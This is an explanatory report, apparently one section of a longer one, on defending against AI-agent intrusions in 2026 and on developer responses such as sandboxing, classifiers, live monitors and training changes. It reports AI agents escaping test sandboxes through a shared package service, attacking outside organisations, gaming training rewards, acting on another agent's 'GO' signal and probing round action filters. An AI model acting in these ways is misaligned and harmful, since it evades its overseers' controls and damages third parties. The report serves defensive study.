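If all four answers are yes, the agency has three days to fix the flaw and must check whether somebody got in before the patch, because patching does not remove an intruder. At one large agency that CISA analysed, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait until the next upgrade. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to meet the new deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can do it.

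Google Cloud recommends blocking the attack at the edge of the network within 24 hours and installing the full patch within 72. Patching within 72 hours would still have been too slow to protect marimo. If an exposed server can't safely stay unpatched that long, it is probably better to take it offline.

Faster patching takes staff time and can cause outages when an update goes wrong. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects AI to uncover so many flaws that organisations will face a surge of urgent updates, according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*.

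Protecting credentials can help against flaws that can't be patched yet because the maker doesn't know about them. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believes criminals developed with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step of a popular administration tool, but the attacker still needed a valid password.

### Detecting what an intruder achieves

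Agents can change addresses, as the May intruder did, and rewrite commands with almost no effort. But an intruder has to read a secret to steal it, and the secrets store can record every read. Changing a permission and copying a table also leave records, whatever command was used. An alert on the new administrator role that Zealot's agent gave its own account would have worked whichever route the agent took to that point.

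Elastic recommends watching for four such outcomes:

- A program that processes uploads starts a command line or a download tool.
- Something collects credentials.
- Somebody uses those credentials in an unusual way.
- A new program contacts an unusual address.

Elastic advises leaving these alerts on even when an approved coding assistant triggers them. The company sells the detection rules, and its demonstration replayed the Hugging Face attack with mock data. It doesn't report how many false alarms the rules raise. Elastic also lists signs that an intruder is an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded, but suggests using these signs only as supporting evidence.

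False alarms are the main difficulty, because legitimate programs read secrets and change permissions all day. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (Elsharkawy, 2026) tested how much the surrounding activity helps distinguish suspicious permission changes from legitimate ones, using 207 pairs of changes in a research account on Amazon's cloud. Both changes in a pair were identical, but one came amid normal activity and the other amid suspicious activity, such as repeated errors or a login without a second factor. A model given only the permissions scored both the same, while a model also given the activity logs ranked the suspicious one higher in 200 pairs (96.6%).

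This is good evidence that the logs contain what an analyst needs, but it probably overstates how well the method would work in a company. The correct scores came from a formula rather than a panel of analysts, and the formula used some of the same kinds of information that the model saw. The activity also came from only 12 patterns.

Platforms must also keep the logs out of the intruder's reach. CISA recommends storing them on a separate, tamper-protected system, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*.

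Decoy credentials cause few false alarms. They are keys that open nothing and that no legitimate program uses, so any attempt to use one is suspicious. An intruder who finds 20 keys, two of them decoys, and tries five at random has about a 45% chance of trying a decoy. An agent that tests all 20 will certainly try one. In the AgentCyberRange tests, agents repeatedly set off decoys. But attackers can tell their agents to distrust anything that is easy to find, so decoys may become less effective.

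### Why many actions don't guarantee detection

Suppose each action an intruder takes has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. An intruder who needs 12 actions is noticed about 1% of the time (1 − 0.999^12). One who takes 17,600 actions, roughly the number Hugging Face recovered, has a greater than 99.99999% chance of raising at least one alarm and raises 17.6 on average. The chance passes 50% after 693 actions, which an agent running 1,500 commands an hour would reach in about 28 minutes.

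This calculation wrongly assumes that the actions are independent. A detection rule that misses a command once will usually miss it every time, and a machine without sensors raises no alarms. Suppose instead that one type of action in a thousand always raises an alarm and the others never do. An intruder who takes 17,600 actions of only 50 types would then have about a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Agents often repeat actions, so counting their actions overstates how likely they are to be detected.

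Legitimate activity raises alarms too. If a company's own programs take ten million actions a day and raise alarms at the same 0.1% rate, its staff get 10,000 false alarms a day and can easily overlook the intruder's 17 or 18.

An alarm also has no effect until a person or program acts on it. Hugging Face and Datadog both had systems that detected the agents but did not stop them.

### How well do AI defenders perform?

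AI models can read far more alerts than people can, but their measured results in investigations are modest. *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* tested agents on 28 questions about a company's live Amazon cloud, such as which identities can read a set of files. Each system was scored on the share of all valid findings it reported, weighted by importance. Claude Code scored 0.34, Codex 0.28 and Sola's own product 0.55. The true shares are probably lower, because the test counted only findings that at least one of the three systems had reported.

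Some wrong answers were also confident. After sampling 40 of the company's roughly 5,000 storage buckets, Claude Code reported that none had access rules, but 65 had rules that let anyone read them. A random sample of 40 would miss all 65 about 59% of the time, so the sample was too small to support the answer. This kind of error is worse for a defender, who will stop looking if they believe the answer, than for an attacker, who can try something else.

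The same paper collects results from other benchmarks:

| Task | Best or reported result |
|---|---|
| Investigating an attack in 57 tables of logs from a test Azure environment | Reward of 0.606 |
| Reconstructing the steps of an attack | 39.6% of the steps |
| Resolving compliance and security problems in live Kubernetes clusters | 25.2% of the scenarios |

The tests differ too much to rank the results, and some come from 2025 models. Agents also did poorly at threat hunting, which means searching records for an attack without an alert to start from. None of the figures in the table measures how well an agent contains an attack in progress.

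A larger budget seems to help defenders less than attackers. In one evaluation that the paper cites, doubling the amount an agent could spend changed its defensive score by less than a point. On AISI's simulated company network, a larger budget let attacking agents get much further. The tests differ, but one plausible reason for the gap is that an attacker can use extra attempts to find a single route that works. Each attempt shows the attacker whether it succeeded, while a defender who has missed something gets no such signal.

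AI defenders have done better in some practical work. Hugging Face's model helped reconstruct the July attack in hours instead of days, and Google uses agents to find and fix software flaws. In both cases, people could check the results before relying on them.

### The risk of letting an AI defender act alone

An AI defender that can stop an attack needs permission to suspend accounts, disconnect machines or change access rules, and an intruder who takes it over gets all of its permissions. In their guidance, the NCSC and its partner agencies abroad warn about agents that have overly broad access, behave unpredictably or act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

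Mistaken suspensions do harm even when there is no intruder. If a system suspends 1,000 accounts a month and 99% of those suspensions are correct, it shuts out ten legitimate users or programs a month, one of which might process payments. An attacker could also trigger a mistaken suspension by making an important account look compromised, or by planting misleading text in the logs that the model reads.

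The risk of automatic containment depends on what the system may do without a person's approval. Suspending one token for ten minutes is easy to undo and could interrupt an attack like Zealot's. Deleting a server or shutting down a database should wait until a person approves it. CISA's advice to choose in advance which staff may contain an attack helps because the person on duty doesn't have to find a manager first.

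### What national cyber agencies advise

On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) told leaders that AI would transform cyber risk within months. They advised leaders to expose fewer systems, patch faster, deal with unsupported software, limit access and rehearse for breaches, and said that none of this advice was new.

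In the autumn, criminals and state groups began using ARTEX and similar harnesses widely, and the agencies' advice became more specific. The NCSC published an eight-point plan on 24 November, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* summarises. Much of it is ordinary security work, but some points suit the way agents operate. The NCSC recommends error messages that reveal nothing useful to outsiders, since an agent reads each error before choosing its next step, though vague messages also make errors harder for legitimate users to fix. It also recommends limiting requests per account, token and session, which works even when an intruder keeps changing addresses, and using decoys, partly because they use up an agent's time and budget.

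CISA published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) on 30 November. CISA said it had responded to numerous incidents involving these frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organisations, but gave no number. It found that the frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous without changing the techniques. On 1 December, the FBI announced a six-step programme called Countershift, whose aims include getting intrusions reported sooner, according to Zurier's *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (2026).

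After two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardened test network, Peter Haigh of the NCSC added more demanding advice, Infosecurity Magazine reports. He wants organisations to deal with vulnerabilities in exposed systems within hours, be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running, and take offline any old system they can't patch or monitor.

### Are the basics enough?

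The agencies' main argument for basic security is that agents exploit familiar weaknesses. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, but that none of the weaknesses were new. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* cites the NCSC's finding that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. Basic measures might not have prevented all of these incidents, because the categories are broad and attacks on public-facing applications can include zero-days.

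Others think that people are now too slow. John Harmon, an executive at Elastic, told MeriTalk that defenders "can't answer machine-speed intrusions with only human-speed processes". He cited Elastic's finding that attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. Elastic sells automated defences, but the timings in the other cases support his point. The problem isn't limited to AI, since a person with a prepared script repeated the May intruder's route in eight seconds.

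In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, recommends "defensive minimalism", which means removing every service, feature and long-lived credential that people don't really need. He points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour. He also argues that skilled attackers used to concentrate on valuable targets, but agents are cheap enough to examine everyone's forgotten websites and old code, so small companies can no longer rely on being overlooked.

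The NCSC expects AI to become the best defence against these attacks eventually, but wants organisations to fix the basics while the technology matures. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* argues that defenders can't use AI the way attackers do, because attackers face mostly technical problems, while defenders often need agreement from the people who depend on a system before changing it. Even so, the NCSC is planning a national system of defensive agents, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*.

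Basic security looks like the better investment for most organisations today, because an agent can't use a permission that doesn't exist, however fast it works, and because so many known flaws remain unpatched. But it isn't enough on its own, since GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardened network in every run. Astra typically needed more than 15 hours, though, while Zealot, with one overly powerful account, reportedly needed two or three minutes. Good basic security can therefore slow an attack enough for people to stop it, and automatic blocking is most necessary where a single stolen key gives direct access to valuable data.

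## What AI developers can do: isolated tests, misuse filters and access for defenders

Unlike the targets of an attack, the companies that build AI models can limit what a model is able to reach during a test, block its actions while it works, train it differently, and choose who may use it first. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps in all four areas in 2026, many of them after that summer's intrusions.

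### OpenAI's new test environment

In July, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could connect to Artifactory, a shared package service that could reach the internet. OpenAI now blocks both direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work. If such a task needs web content, a separate service supplies stored copies. OpenAI is also limiting the rest of its research network to approved outside addresses.

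High-risk code must also run inside virtual machines, each of which has its own operating system core. Containers share their host's core, as The Stack explains, so an agent that exploits a flaw in it may be able to take over the whole machine.

Stronger sandboxes alone would probably not have stopped the July agents. On 9 July, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI's network controls blocked one of them from reaching the internet, and it got out through Artifactory instead.

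Removing shared credentials wasn't enough either. OpenAI had withdrawn the agents' shared Artifactory credential from new research work by 6 July. Two days later, an agent started a new message board using requests that needed no login.

OpenAI now has separate network controls around each sandbox and around the wider cluster. If each layer had a 0.1% chance of failing against any one agent, at least one of 10,000 agents would almost certainly get past a single layer, but the chance of any getting past two independent layers would be about 1%. A shared service that both layers trust would cancel this advantage, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

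OpenAI has also changed how it responds to alerts. In June, on-call staff let the ExploitGym test continue after an alert. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under this rule, staff could have stopped the agents about five hours earlier on 19 July. OpenAI is also building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds, and is deciding in advance who can stop a run and who approves notices to affected companies.

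California's SB 53 also requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. Most types of incident in the law's definition involve death or injury, which nobody has reported in these cases. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face intrusion might qualify, but only if the agents' secret use of Artifactory counts as deception. New York's reporting law does not take effect until January 2027.

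### Anthropic's conditions for outside testers

In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it overlooked model tests in this effort, especially those run by outsiders. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to accept a set of conditions. Most of these conditions correspond to a mistake in one of the 2026 cases.

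| Condition | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| No internet access by default, checked before each test | Irregular's exercises had an open connection |
| The model first tries to break out, offline and under close supervision | OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws |
| Testers confirm that the task can be solved | Claude Opus 4.6 lost its target, and some ExploitGym problems were probably impossible |
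| The prompt lists permitted targets and actions | Claude's prompts did not say which systems were off limits |
| A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model leaves the permitted area | AISI had no monitoring designed to watch its test as it ran |

Anthropic also wants prompts to instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that it has no internet access. Claude's prompts stated this, but it did have access.

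Written limits can quickly lose their effect, as reminders did in Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident. A rule in the first prompt of a 34-hour run may therefore have little effect by the end, so the monitor is a more important condition than the written limits.

When a test needs internet access, as AISI's did, Anthropic will work with the testers to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its limits.

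### Filters that block requests and actions

Anthropic tested whether the safeguards on its commercial products would have stopped the three incidents it disclosed in July. These safeguards include misuse classifiers, which can end a session, and auto mode, a filter in Claude Code that checks each action before it runs. If auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

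| Model in the incident | Misuse classifiers | Actions auto mode would have refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Would have blocked the run | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Would have blocked the run | 55% |
| Internal research model | Would have blocked the run | 7% |

The classifiers' perfect score is less impressive because they were reacting to prompts that openly described a hacking exercise. They still flagged more than 40% of the turns in each run when Anthropic showed them only the model's actions, and one flag is enough to end a session.

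This sensitivity is also why testers turn the classifiers off, so the classifiers can protect the public product but not the kind of test in which these incidents happened.

Anthropic counts auto mode as a success in the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 incidents. After refusing three actions in a row, auto mode asks the user whether to continue. If refusals were independent, an agent with 66% of its actions refused would trigger this question after about seven actions on average, and an agent with 7% refused would trigger it after more than 3,000. In the replays, Mythos 5 often tried to get around refusals, but only with simple changes. Anthropic did not test enough of these attempts to estimate how often they would succeed.

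Anthropic built a live monitor for its own tests and training that looks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but the company built it after learning about them. One kind of monitor that reviews runs afterwards would have missed one of the incidents.

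OpenAI reports similar results for a filter in its coding agent, Codex, that uses a second model to review risky actions. In preliminary experiments, the filter would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tested from the Hugging Face attack. All these figures come from the developers, who built the filters and knew what the agents had done. They are good evidence that a filter could have caught these attacks, but weaker evidence that it would catch attacks that look different.

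### Training models to stop

Both companies think flawed training tasks contributed to the attacks. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and an automatic scorer rewards good results. If the model can cheat the scorer, or can succeed only by cheating, training rewards it for cheating.

In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards. By spring, the company was creating practice environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, including broken tasks and rewards that a model could game. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings, so some flawed environments stayed in use.

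To find out how much harm such tasks do, Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that models could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other organisations' systems. It did not misbehave as much before this training, so the flawed tasks were evidently a cause. But the experiment concentrated flawed tasks that normally make up a small part of training, so it doesn't show how much they contributed to the real incidents.

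Anthropic also has tasks that teach a model to accept failure. To test them, it continued training Mythos 5 from one midpoint in two ways and scored how far each version argued itself into ignoring limits or evidence, from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). The average score fell from 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8 in the version trained with more of these tasks and 4.1 in the version Anthropic released. The shared starting point makes this better evidence than a comparison between different models. However, another model assigned the scores, and they measure reasoning rather than harmful actions.

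OpenAI is changing its scorers to assess how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and to reward a model for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping. OpenAI also trains models to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. During the July attack, one agent paused because it doubted whether it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO".

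OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the research model that had led the attack. The company also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned run.

There is less evidence that OpenAI's changes have worked. The newer GPT-6 Astra did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's simulated scenarios, although that result may overstate the danger. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a later model for security researchers, which the company trained to stay within limits the researchers set. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Good behaviour in similar tests would therefore be weak evidence of how the model would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

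### Who gets the strongest models first

Developers can also delay a model's general release and let defenders use it first. In April, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations so they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations got access, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June.

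In October, Anthropic combined this project with its programme for vetted security professionals. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Defensive work such as incident response and malware analysis | Security teams, operators of critical infrastructure, open-source maintainers and researchers who have reported flaws before |
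| Red Team | The above, plus authorised test attacks | Organisations only |
| Specialized | Tests of safety-critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems | A small group that Anthropic vets with the US government |

OpenAI opened its own programme more widely, announcing in April in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, it introduced two levels of access. Daybreak Blue provides general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, and Daybreak Red provides specialised hacking models for authorised testing. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse.

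Opening these programmes more widely helps more defenders but also creates more accounts that a criminal could steal. A stolen account with reduced safeguards would be more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that Anthropic's Red Team tier therefore requires company verification and a login method that resists phishing.

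### Many flaws found, far fewer fixed

Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software had found about 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of these flaws have a high or critical severity rating. The partners' figures come from only 33 organisations, so the full total is probably much higher. Punto Informatico reports more than 9,300 patches. If each patch fixed one flaw, about 7% of the flaws found would be fixed.

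The public record shows far fewer fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic by November, and Anthropic had marked only 217 of them as fixed. Since September, it had added almost 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. These findings seem to come mainly from open-source software, which often depends on volunteers, while the 9,300 patches include companies' repairs to their own products. Anthropic has also said that it misses some fixes because maintainers don't announce them.

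Checking the reports also takes maintainers' time. In May, Anthropic said experts had checked 1,752 findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were high or critical. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. According to VulnCheck, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, later decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities.

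In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that outsiders had to trust Anthropic's figures because the company would not release details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them, but that reason no longer applies once users have installed the fix.

Sending maintainers a patch with each report should reduce their work. OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to prepare patches for 948 possible flaws in the core of the Linux operating system, according to The Vanguard USA. The search cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per possible flaw. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces a $35 million fund for securing open-source software.

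Many flaws can remain in software even after developers fix hundreds. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, but GPT-6 Cyber later found at least 81 new ones. Defenders may therefore need early access to each stronger model, because the previous one will have missed some flaws.

### Would these programmes have helped Hugging Face?

Commercial models refused to help with much of Hugging Face's forensic work in July. Anthropic's Defense tier and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue cover incident response and malware analysis, so they address this problem for companies that join before an attack.

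Even approved users complain about restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates. In November, according to The Vanguard USA, some researchers said that Daybreak Blue's limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without safeguards.

A company that wants to keep its logs in-house will still need an open-weight model as a backup, like the GLM 5.2 that Hugging Face ran on its own machines. Sherman (2026) notes in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that this Chinese model helped an American company respond to an attack by American models.

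### Open-weight models and the value of delay

An attacker can avoid all these safeguards by using an open-weight model, because nobody can force its users to run a classifier. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* reports that the security company ThreatDown found more than 6,000 models labeled "guardrail-free" on Hugging Face, with 22 million downloads in 30 days. Downloads overstate the number of users, and many of these models are probably too weak to carry out a long attack, but criminals still have many to choose from.

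The best argument for safeguards on closed models is that they give defenders months to fix flaws before open-weight models catch up and criminals can search for those flaws with a model that no one monitors. Developers may also notice and ban attackers who use the strongest models, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign.

The value of the delay depends on how fast defenders repair their software. The 9,300 patches came out over about six months. At that rate, 33,000 patches for the serious flaws would take about 21 months, while AISI estimated in July that open-weight models were only 4 to 7 months behind. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since one patch can fix several flaws and developers can fix the most dangerous ones first. But some of the 9,300 patches fixed less serious flaws. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw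 was, as in the exploit_agent case that Google reported.

The delay is therefore most useful for software that updates quickly, such as web browsers, and for flaws that would expose many organisations at once. It helps much less with old servers that nobody maintains. If AISI's estimated lag had applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have caught up with it between August and November 2026, but defenders may have had longer because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.
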